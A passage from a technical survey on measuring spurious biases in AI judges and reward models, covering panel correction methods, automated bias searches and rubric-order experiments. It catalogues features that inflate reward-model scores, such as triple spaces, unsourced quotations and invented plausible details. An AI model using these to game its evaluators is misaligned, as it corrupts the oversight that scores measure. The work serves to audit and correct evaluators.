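How much the problem matters depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues asked 15 judges to compare answers in pools of 30. Exactly five answers in each pool had no false statements, and the researchers measured what share of those five ended up in the top five. They assigned elaboration independently of quality, so the assumption behind the correction was true by design.

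| Judge | Estimated bias toward elaboration | Share found, uncorrected | Share found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
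| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The correction improved five cheap judges by 0.20 to 0.32 and made no difference to the frontier judges, which already found all five answers. It made Claude Haiku 4.5, which favored terse answers, slightly worse. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen, each tested on ten pools, were statistically significant. The other three cheap judges had three to five pools each, too few to reach significance whatever the result.

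A judge can pick a perfect top five and still be biased. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all the fully correct answers despite an estimated bias of 0.46, because they were so clearly better than the rest that a moderate preference for elaboration could not push them out. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on only one pool and had a position term of 1.36, so the first of two equally good answers would win about 80% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of answers changed few verdicts from 2026 language models. Both findings can hold if most of the pairs Lukassen and colleagues tested had a clear winner, since a position term mainly changes verdicts between close answers.

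The frontier judges cost 10 to 100 times as much per comparison, so large evaluations often use cheap judges. The confusion between bias and quality did the most damage with those judges.

### Why adding judges does not settle it

Developers often combine the scores of several judges to cancel out individual errors, but this does not remove errors that the judges share. Twenty judges that all give longer answers higher scores can agree as closely as twenty that all give better answers higher scores.

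Shin and Sala make this precise with a simplified panel. Let q be the quality of an answer and c some irrelevant property, such as length. Both vary from answer to answer as independent standard normal variables. The panel's scores are

score vector = u·q + v·c

where u lists how strongly each judge responds to quality and v how strongly each responds to length. The vectors u and v have length one and are perpendicular. Now rotate both vectors by an angle t and rotate the two variables to match:

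u′ = cos(t)·u + sin(t)·v and v′ = −sin(t)·u + cos(t)·v

q′ = cos(t)·q + sin(t)·c and c′ = −sin(t)·q + cos(t)·c

Multiplying out gives u′q′ + v′c′ = uq + vc, so the scores are the same. The new variables q′ and c′ are also independent and standard normal. An auditor who sees only scores therefore cannot tell whether u or u′ is the direction of quality.

Suppose two judges' scores depend on quality q and length c, which are uncorrelated and have the same spread. In one explanation, both judges reward quality equally, but judge 1 likes length and judge 2 dislikes it, so their scores are (q + c)/√2 and (q − c)/√2. In the other, judge 1 measures quality perfectly and judge 2 only penalizes length, so their scores are q and −c. Both explanations predict two uncorrelated scores with the same spread, so even unlimited scores would not show which one is true. If the first is true, we should average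 the judges' scores to cancel out length, but if the second is true, we should ignore judge 2.

### What CARE assumes

The theorem relies on two special conditions: normal distributions, and quality and length varying by the same amount. A panel that departs from these conditions may leave traces of its hidden factors in the scores. An earlier method, CARE, looks for them. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, begin with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the other judges are taken into account. They split it into two parts:

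inverse covariance = S − L

S is sparse (mostly zeros) and contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. L has low rank (a few patterns generate all of it) and contains the influence of hidden factors such as quality and verbosity. The method assumes the strongest pattern in L reflects quality and uses it to weight the judges.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden factors leaves L unchanged. They rule out rotations with further assumptions, each of which could fail in an ordinary audit.

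One condition for separating quality from bias using scores alone is that the hidden factors have no direct link to each other. This fails if, for example, longer answers tend to be better. Another is that the judges' links to different factors are orthogonal, which means that multiplying each judge's link to quality by its link to length and adding up the products must give zero. If every judge responds positively to both quality and length, every product is positive and the sum cannot be zero. The condition holds if each judge responds to only one factor, but then some of the judges would respond only to length. Zhao and colleagues note that real datasets commonly violate the orthogonality condition, and offer an adjustment. In a simulation, the adjustment reduced the error when the factors overlapped and slightly increased it when they did not.

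Even after CARE finds the right factors, it has to identify which one is quality. Choosing the strongest is reasonable for a competent panel. But for a panel like the cheap judges above, the strongest shared factor might be a preference for elaboration, and CARE would then treat that bias as quality and remove quality as a bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor instead. On a dataset of peer reviews, one factor that CARE set aside had a correlation of 0.49 with length. This shows that the factor resembles length, but not that length was irrelevant to quality in that dataset.

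A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles scores that fall into distinct clusters. It assumes that quality and the confounder are each either high or low, which produces four clusters of score patterns. It then splits the judges into three groups that are independent of one another given the hidden factors. The method can locate the four clusters from patterns across all three groups together. A rotation would move the clusters, so the ambiguity in the normal case disappears. Deciding which clusters represent good answers still requires a rule or some labels.

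On six datasets of numerical ratings, CARE had the lowest error of the five methods compared, up to 26.8% below majority voting. Its results on preference data were uneven. On SHP, a set of human preferences, the basic version was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a simple majority vote and 69.5% for CARE-Tensor. On a dataset of toxic comments, the basic version did better than CARE-Tensor. Without labels, a user could not have known which version to trust. Zhao and colleagues used labels to tune the method, setting aside 15% of each dataset to do so.

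### When a ranking survives an inaccurate judge

An auditor who only wants to rank systems may need less information. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) find in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that the number of score levels affects whether a judge's scores determine the true order of several systems, even if they don't determine how good each one is.

With two levels, such as pass and fail, recorded scores can identify the order of systems by accuracy under fairly mild assumptions. Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system with accuracy π has a pass rate of 0.3 + 0.5π, so two systems with pass rates of 60% and 50% have true accuracies of 60% and 40%. If the judge instead passed 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the same pass rates would imply accuracies of 62.5% and 50%. The implied accuracies change, but the order stays the same for any judge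 that is more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one.

This can fail with just three levels. In the example below, each judge has the same error rates for both systems, and neither judge is more likely to give the lowest score to a better answer.

| System | Share of answers scored 1, 2 and 3 | True mean if the judge is always right | True mean if the judge gives half of the true 2s a score of 1 |
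|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 10%, 40% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The recorded scores are consistent with both an accurate judge and one that is harsh on middling answers, but system A is better in the first case and system B in the second. Vossler and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can arise on a scale with any number of levels from three up, and with any number of judges. Many benchmarks use such scales.

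Some rankings still hold, because every plausible set of judge error rates may give the same order when two systems have very different scores. Vossler and colleagues therefore put a prior on the judge's uncertain error rates and vary it to see which rankings change.

The favorable result for two levels does not help much against spurious features, because it requires the judge to have the same error rates for every system. A judge that favors padding has different error rates for a system that pads. Suppose it passes 80% of correct and 30% of wrong plain answers, but 90% of correct and 50% of wrong padded ones. A padding system that is correct 50% of the time then has a pass rate of 70%, higher than the 65% of a plain system that is correct 70% of the time. Vossler and colleagues allow one exception to equal error rates, for a judge that treats its own answers differently, and the order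 of the systems is then still identified if there are at least two judges and four systems.

### What observational data can refute

Recorded scores can sometimes contradict the claim that a judge ignores a feature, but testing that claim requires an assumption about how the feature got into the answers.

Suppose padding is unrelated to everything else in the answers, perhaps because a program added it to a random half of them. If the judge ignores padding, padded and plain answers must then have the same distribution of scores, apart from chance. A clear difference between the distributions therefore shows that the judge does not ignore padding.

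Suppose instead that padding is more common in correct answers but otherwise unrelated to their content. A score difference between all padded and all plain answers would then not show that padding affects the judge's scores. But a judge that ignores padding must still give the same distribution of scores to padded and plain answers that are equally correct. The judge in the boiling-water example gives correct answers an average of 9 points with padding and 8 without, so it does not ignore padding. This test needs a record of which answers are correct.

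*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives tests of this kind for text classifiers and shows that the right test depends on the causal structure behind the data. An auditor who assumes the wrong structure may conclude that an unbiased judge is biased. A biased judge can also pass the test, because a preference for padding in some answers can cancel a dislike of it in others, so that the scores look the same overall.

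### One answer at two levels of elaboration

Position bias could be measured because the same answer could appear in two positions. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to elaboration by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Both versions have the same quality θ but different values of x. Adding d to the quality of the elaborate version would also add it to the terse version, so part of the bias can no longer be counted as quality.

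When the judge compares the two versions of one answer, the qualities cancel. The log-odds that the version shown first wins are

c + κ if the elaborate version comes first, and −c + κ if the terse version does.

Half the difference between these two numbers is c, and half their sum is κ. If the elaborate version wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, c is about 0.90 and κ about 0.49. Here c is positive because the judge favors the elaborate version even after allowing for its position.

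Xu and colleagues reanalyzed the same verdicts from the 48 pools, this time giving the model data on which versions shared the same content.

| Sets of statements in each pool | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about c with a separate quality for each version (nats) | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Evidence about c with one quality for both versions (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

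Once the versions shared the same quality value, more comparisons did help, and the model could estimate c without a prior. Adding a prior still pulls the estimate toward zero. With 40 sets of statements, a weak prior on quality moved the estimate by 0.09 on average and a strong one by 0.66. This is ordinary shrinkage, which a user can reduce by weakening the prior or collecting more data.

With this design, it no longer matters whether longer answers tend to be better, but the two versions must be equally good. That assumption was reasonable here because the added clauses had no content. If an elaborate version also explained something more clearly, c would include a reward for the better explanation. The estimate is also specific to this kind of elaboration.

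### Paired differences in a panel

VoirDire uses edited answers to resolve the rotation problem. In the example with two judges, suppose an edit adds one unit of length without changing quality. If both judges respond to quality and length, their scores would change by +0.71 and −0.71. If judge 1 measures only quality and judge 2 only length, the changes would be 0 and −1. Both explanations fit the original scores, so VoirDire uses the score changes to tell them apart.

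The method has five steps.

1. Choose several kinds of edit that should not affect quality, such as shortening a text, turning a list into prose, adding a quotation mark to every line or swapping two answers. A program makes the simple changes, and a language model does the rewriting.
2. Discard rewrites that fail automatic checks. A rewrite must keep every number and the same count of negations, add no web addresses, and stay within limits on length and word overlap.
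3. Have the same judges score the original and edited versions, and record the vector of changes Δ for each pair.
4. Average the products ΔΔᵀ over all pairs to get a matrix G, which shows how strongly each judge reacts to the edits and which judges react together. Then replace each score vector x with x − αGx/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.
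5. Choose weights w for the judges that make the ratio Var(w·x) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²) as large as possible, using the corrected scores. This favors judges whose scores distinguish between answers but do not react to the edits. The constant ρ limits how much the reactions count.

With α = 1, the fourth step gives the right answer in both versions of the example. If both judges respond to quality and length, it replaces each judge's score with the average of the two, and length cancels. If judge 2 responds only to length, it sets judge 2's score to zero and leaves judge 1's unchanged. The matrix uses the changes rather than their deviations from the average change, because a judge that adds a point to every padded answer has no deviations.

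Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight judges, using 32 pairs for each kind of edit. It beat every other method, including CARE, on all but the toxic comments dataset, where CARE did slightly better. On Yelp, where the judges had to infer a review's star rating from its text, the average error fell from 0.694 to 0.508. On Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.6%. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, VoirDire reduced error on ratings by an average of 7.4% and raised accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

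These gains depend on labeled data as well as the edits. Shin and Sala made the edits without labels, but they used labeled validation data to choose which kinds to keep and how strongly to apply the correction (α). For Yelp, they kept 4 of 30 kinds of edit. On three datasets, they chose an α of zero, so the edits affected only the judges' weights.

A more direct test used pairs of answers with and without decorative formatting, and with and without added references. Shin and Sala fixed the settings in advance and used no quality labels. Adding formatting changed the combined score by an average of 0.304 points, compared with 0.418 for CARE, and adding references changed it by 0.234 points, compared with 0.286 for CARE. Calibrating on other formatting changes, such as numbered points or icons, preserved at least 91% of the benefit for references. This suggests that the judges' reactions to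 formatting and references may overlap, so an auditor might not need an edit for every possible bias. But some of the rewrites also rephrased or expanded the answers, so part of the change in scores could reflect a change in quality.

Shin and Sala's theory separates two sources of error in G. One is chance variation, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The other includes edits that accidentally change quality, and it doesn't shrink. In simulations with the equivalent of unlimited pairs, the method got worse at finding the judges' spurious reactions as more edits changed quality or as those changes got larger.

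## Searching automatically for features nobody has listed

An auditor can measure the effect of padding by editing answers, but only after suspecting padding. An automatic search can find features that few people would think to test, such as triple spaces between words. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one language model propose features in plain language and another edit them into answers, which the reward model then scored. They found that triple spaces raised the scores that Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on a standard benchmark, gave to answers about politics. Movva and colleagues ran sparse autoencoders on preference data, and Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, ran them on AI judges' verdicts. This method can also find unexpected features, but it shows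 only that they correlate with the preferences or verdicts.

### From sampled answers to candidate features

Wang and colleagues count a feature A as a bias if the reward model favors it and a stronger judge does not. They measure two quantities on counterfactual pairs:

R(A) = average treatment effect of A on the reward

J(A) = share of pairs in which the stronger judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

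A feature is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger judge, stood in for human raters.

The search covered 20 topics separately because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. For example, list formatting changed Skywork's reward by an average of 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Within each topic, the search has six steps.

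1. A language model writes prompts on the topic. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores first, so that the model looks for flaws in what are really the high-scoring answers. They also don't mention reward model biases, in case the model just lists the famous ones.
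3. A language model groups proposals with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, for a starting set of 64.
4. GPT-5 mini edits each feature into sampled answers, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the stronger judge then compare the versions, which gives R(A) and J(A).
5. The search drops the worst candidates on each measure and keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
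6. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 4.

After five rounds of testing and 320 candidates, the search keeps ten per topic. The triple-space feature emerged in the fourth round:

| Round | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
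| 4 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

It began with a typo in one sampled answer. The reward model penalized typos and doubled words, so a search for high rewards alone would probably have dropped both. They presumably survived because the stronger judge almost never preferred them, which put them near the frontier.

### Why candidates need fresh data

An automatic search keeps the features with the strongest estimated effects, but every estimate is partly due to chance. If none of 320 features had any effect and we tested each at the usual 5% level, about 16 would still pass. Testing those 16 again on the same answers would produce the same false positives.

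Political scientists worked on this problem before AI judges existed. In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) looked for the parts of a political candidate's biography that influence voters, without choosing the parts in advance. They randomly assigned biographies to survey respondents and divided the texts and responses into two sets. They used a statistical model to discover features in the first set, then estimated the effects of those features in the second. Respondents penalized lawyers and career politicians and favored candidates with military service or advanced degrees.

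*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) gives a second reason to separate the data. When a model learns a feature from texts and responses, the feature's definition depends on those responses. If one voter had answered differently, the model might have learned another definition of "lawyer" and reclassified other biographies. The quantity being estimated would then depend on the data used to estimate it. Defining the feature on one set of texts and measuring its effect on another solves both problems.

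Wang and colleagues used separate prompts for the search, validation and final test. In validation, three models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) rewrote the answers, because a single rewriter might make the same unintended change every time.

They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect. With ten candidates, the original p-value must be below 0.005 for the corrected one to be below 0.05. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it also misses some real effects. Wang and colleagues then manually removed duplicates and features that people would not mind.

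The final test required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. For each feature, Wang and colleagues took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it and multiplied it by 17, the number of candidates left across all topics. The result had to be below 0.01, so the middle p-value had to be below about 0.0003.

### What the search found

The 17 candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten passed the final test for both models, meaning Skywork significantly favored the feature and Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly disfavored it. Here are three that passed and two that did not, with results listed in order for the rewriters GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

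| Topic | Feature | R(A) | J(A) | Passed for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from an official or agency | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
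| Python debugging | Ending with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
| TikTok ideas | Long bullets or paragraphs instead of short lines | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

The last row shows why testing on fresh prompts is not enough. GPT-5 mini was the only rewriter used during the search, and its long bullets raised the reward by 6.37, while the other two rewriters' versions raised it by less than 1. GPT-5 mini produced the largest of the three effects for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about 6 expected by chance. It may simply make bolder edits, but the search may also have selected features that happened to work well with the way GPT-5 mini edits, which only tests with a different rewriter can reveal.

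The effect of triple spaces was positive in 13 topics and negative in 7, ranging from +2.37 for people seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for requests to draft a workplace email. The average over all 20 topics was 0.07, so a search that pooled them would probably have missed the effect.

The fake quotations led Wang and colleagues to write a broader feature themselves, which adds false but not obviously false details to answers about made-up events. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, about twice the effect of a quotation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. The rewriters had instructions to preserve length and tone and to keep refusals as refusals, so the increase is unlikely to come from refusals becoming answers. This bias matters more than one toward odd spacing because training on these rewards could teach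 a model to invent facts.

### BiasScope and its answer key

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) searches for biases in prompted judges, using known correct answers in place of a stronger judge. The search starts with a list of seven known biases and the answer pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, edits the worse answer in each pair to exploit a bias from the list, while trying not to correct the answer. The judge under test then compares the answers and explains its verdicts. Whenever the judge chooses the worse answer, Lai and colleagues ask it to elaborate on its mistaken reasoning, and the teacher names the biases that this elaboration suggests.

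The teacher then edits each new bias into the wrong answers of JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding with objectively correct verdicts. If the judge makes more errors on the edited pairs than on the original ones, the bias is added to the list. The loop runs up to four times, each time with a longer list.

Lai and colleagues tested seven small judges and found between 14 (Qwen3-8B) and 48 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) biases in each. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text exactly. On average, the edits raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points in math.

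The acceptance rule makes the number of biases hard to interpret. Any rise in errors counts, with no significance test or correction for the number of candidates. Since rewriting an answer can flip some verdicts by chance, a feature with no effect has nearly an even chance of passing. The average increases were also measured on the same JudgeBench pairs used to select the biases. If chance alone moved the error rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, the features with no effect that passed would show an average increase of 1.6 points. That is too little to explain the whole 6.9-point increase, but some of the weakest judge's 48 biases may well be noise, since that judge was close to guessing even on the original pairs.

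Length may also account for much of the effect. On RewardBench, the edits raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% after Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to roughly their original length. A Mistral judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, but only to 36.1% after the cut. Lai and colleagues take the remaining increases as evidence that length is not the whole explanation. However, these increases are small, and cutting an answer can remove the added feature along with the extra length, so this check can't separate the feature's effect from that of length.

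They also used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The teacher made ten biased versions of each JudgeBench pair, or 6,200 in total. Lai and colleagues kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged incorrectly in both answer orders, and human reviewers removed 163 in which the two answers had become equivalent. On the remaining 1,178 pairs, four of five strong models did about as well as guessing or worse. GPT-4o, an older model, was wrong 74.7% of the time, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong 20.4% of the time. The ten biases came from a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters, so biases found in a small model can carry over to larger ones. But the error rates do not measure how often these biases change verdicts in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only pairs that Qwen3-32B had already misjudged.

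### Correlations that a model does not use

A search that relies only on correlations can flag a feature that doesn't affect the model's output. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) demonstrates this with text classifiers, including two, BERT and RoBERTa, that classify whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each proposed feature as a line of code that returns true or false. Running the code on the whole dataset shows how often the feature occurs with each label. Ravuru and Srivastava test these associations on one part of the data and retest the survivors on another. For multiple testing, they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest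 and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ (k/m) · α

where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value and α is the chosen limit. It then accepts the first k features. With 100 tests and α = 0.05, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0005 from every feature, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg accepts ten features if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005. The looser rule suits a search in which every candidate still faces a further test.

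As a further test, Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o remove the feature from a text without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the feature is gone, and another model checks that the label is still correct. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the feature drops significantly, they conclude that the classifier uses the feature.

BERT used 9 of the 10 features that had passed the statistical tests, and RoBERTa used 6. Neither used one of the strongest correlates, "always" or "every" in the first sentence followed by "never" or "no" in the second, even though it made the odds of a contradiction about ten times as high. On two sets of film reviews, the edits showed that BERT used none of the 13 features tested. These were words expressing the reviewer's opinion, and a review that stays positive after losing one such word still contains other evidence for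 the classifier.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages on RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers, without testing any reward model. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were far more common among the preferred answers. This pattern in the dataset does not show that any judge favors apologies, and it may not be a bias, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

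Explanations of individual scores also need testing. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o which features made a reward model score one answer above another, then added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the proposed features moved the reward in the expected direction in both edits. If the test counts only direction, a feature with no effect would pass about a quarter of the time by chance. Training smaller models on the results of such edits raised the share to between 38% and 48%, so most proposals still failed.

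### What a search can miss

A model that proposes features by reading answers can't easily propose one that none of the answers contain. Wang and colleagues studied this by planting biases. They used two copies of a reward model, with one standing in for the stronger judge, and chose a feature such as bulleted lists, section headings or an opening like "Sure". Whenever an answer had the feature, they raised the first copy's score and lowered the second's by the same amount. They also added random noise to both scores.

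The proposal step found the planted feature most reliably when some sampled answers had it and others did not, and less often when it was very rare or nearly universal. It often succeeded even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. But lists and headings are already commonly suspected of influencing scores, so a language model might propose them whatever the scores are. An unusual planted feature would be a harder test. The success rates are also imprecise, because each condition had only ten trials.

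Mutation can reach features that are absent from the sample. For example, none of the sampled answers had triple spaces, but one had a typo. To test whether repeated mutation helps in general, Wang and colleagues compared searches of five, three and one rounds, each with 320 candidates. They scored each search by adding up the effects of the features that survived validation, counting a feature less if it resembled a stronger one. The five-round search did best and the one-round search worst, but they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any surviving features, so a repeat could change the order.

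Even a feature that passes every test may have the wrong description. Egami and colleagues say a label has fidelity when it matches the texts behind it, so that a reader who goes from the label to the texts is not surprised. Some of the features that Wang and colleagues found would surprise a reader, such as "describes common mistakes or oversights that lead to discovery of the activity", which they found for requests to help with unethical behavior. In one example, the original answer refused in five words to explain how to sneak into a concert, and the edit added 24 words about how people get caught. Skywork may give higher scores to those tips, or to any refusal that is longer and less abrupt. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length instead would help distinguish these explanations.

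The search also misses biases that the stronger judge shares. If Skywork and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both favor a confident tone, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards the feature, even if tone has little to do with quality. JudgeBench's answer key avoids this problem, but open-ended questions have no answer key.

The rule also excludes features that don't affect the stronger judge's preferences. "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork's reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no preference. If the phrase in fact made no difference to quality, it is clearly a spurious feature, but it failed the test because a feature must make answers worse to pass. The advice to see a mental health professional passed because Claude preferred answers without it, although some people would consider the advice kind and useful.

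## Measuring a feature's effect by editing the answer

To measure how much a suspected feature affects the score, an auditor can change that feature in an answer and have the judge score both versions. The result is less reliable if the edit also changes anything else. A program can make a few edits exactly, such as swapping the order of two answers. Changing most features requires a language model to rewrite the answer, which usually changes other things too. If a rewrite meant to make a film review more cheerful also corrects its typos, the difference in score reflects both changes.

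### Swapping two answers

Reversing the order of two answers cannot change which one is better. As *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a verdict that changes with the order must therefore be wrong in at least one order.

Zarei and colleagues had four open models summarize 200 Guardian science articles to about a tenth of their length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues found far smaller effects, but they tested newer judges (2026 language models), and Zarei's summaries were all similar in length and often close in quality.

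The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it picked the second in both. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the second in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

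Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they see little difference in quality. Letting judges call the summaries equal, and having them assess each criterion before deciding, reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%, which fits this explanation. However, the pairs whose winner changed with the order were hardly more similar in wording or meaning than the rest, so textual similarity doesn't predict where position will matter.

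Position bias can also vary between tasks. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. On chat answers, *Reliability without Validity* gives the same model a position bias of 0.041, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 0.5 means always choosing the same position. The two judges with the largest biases in that study, Qwen 3 8B at 0.192 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125, almost always gave the same verdict when a request was repeated.

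Other judges change some verdicts by chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on ordinary user questions when Lukassen and colleagues sent it the same prompt twice. They therefore subtract these changes from the effect of an edit:

excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a repeat

If 30 of 100 verdicts change after a swap and 10 change when the same input is judged again, subtracting the 10 leaves an excess of 20. This correction can reverse a comparison between judges. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests before the correction but in only three after it, because typed models rarely change a verdict by chance and so have little to subtract.

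### Changing the rubric and the score labels

If a judge scores one answer at a time, a program can't swap the order of two answers, but it can rearrange the judge's instructions. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) used a prompt with a question, an answer and a rubric defining each score from 1 to 5. They kept the question and answer the same and changed the rest of the prompt. Some versions listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Others replaced the scores with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v), and others added a reference answer with a stated score.

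Five judges scored 5,421 answers from four benchmarks. For the largest benchmark, BiGGen Bench, the table gives the percentage of scores that differed from those the judges gave with a rubric numbered from 1 to 5 and no reference answer.

| Judge | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 46 |
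| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 35 |

Most changes were small. Reversing the rubric moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points among the scores that changed. The largest effect of reordering or relabeling came on another benchmark, where using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores.

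Changing the order of the rubric can make a judge's scores agree better with human scores. On BiGGen Bench, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the reversed rubric and to 0.595 with the random order. Qwen3-8B's correlation rose from 0.509 to 0.522 with the reversed rubric but fell to 0.483 with the random order. The usual order from 1 to 5 is thus a convention, and its scores are as subject to order effects as the others.

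Some of these changes may be due to chance. Li and colleagues set the judges' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but they did not subtract the changes that would have appeared if the judges had simply repeated the same judgments. Zarei and colleagues found that two of their judges still gave inconsistent verdicts at temperature zero.

Adding a reference answer is a different kind of edit because a good one gives the judge useful information. Adding a reference with a score of 5 improved agreement with human scores. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, several judges gave scores close to that score. But Li and colleagues used a different text for each score, so this result mixes the effect of the stated score with that of the text. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate the two effects.

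A judge that often gives a 4 under the usual rubric may favor either that score or the fourth position in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by listing the scores in ten different orders, so that each score appears twice in each position. A judge that ignores position should then choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to 20% for both.

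When a single prompt asked for several scores, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion within the list also changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues also averaged each answer's scores over the ten rubric orders. This changed which of four answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, compared with using only the usual order. For the more strongly biased judges, averaging also brought the scores closer to human scores. Running the usual order ten times produced only 8% of that improvement, so the rubric order was a source of error beyond random variation.

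### The reach of exact edits

Exact edits give the cleanest evidence because the judge scores the same answer each time, so its quality cannot have changed. Any change in the score beyond chance therefore comes from the edit. But these edits are mostly limited to how a prompt presents an answer.

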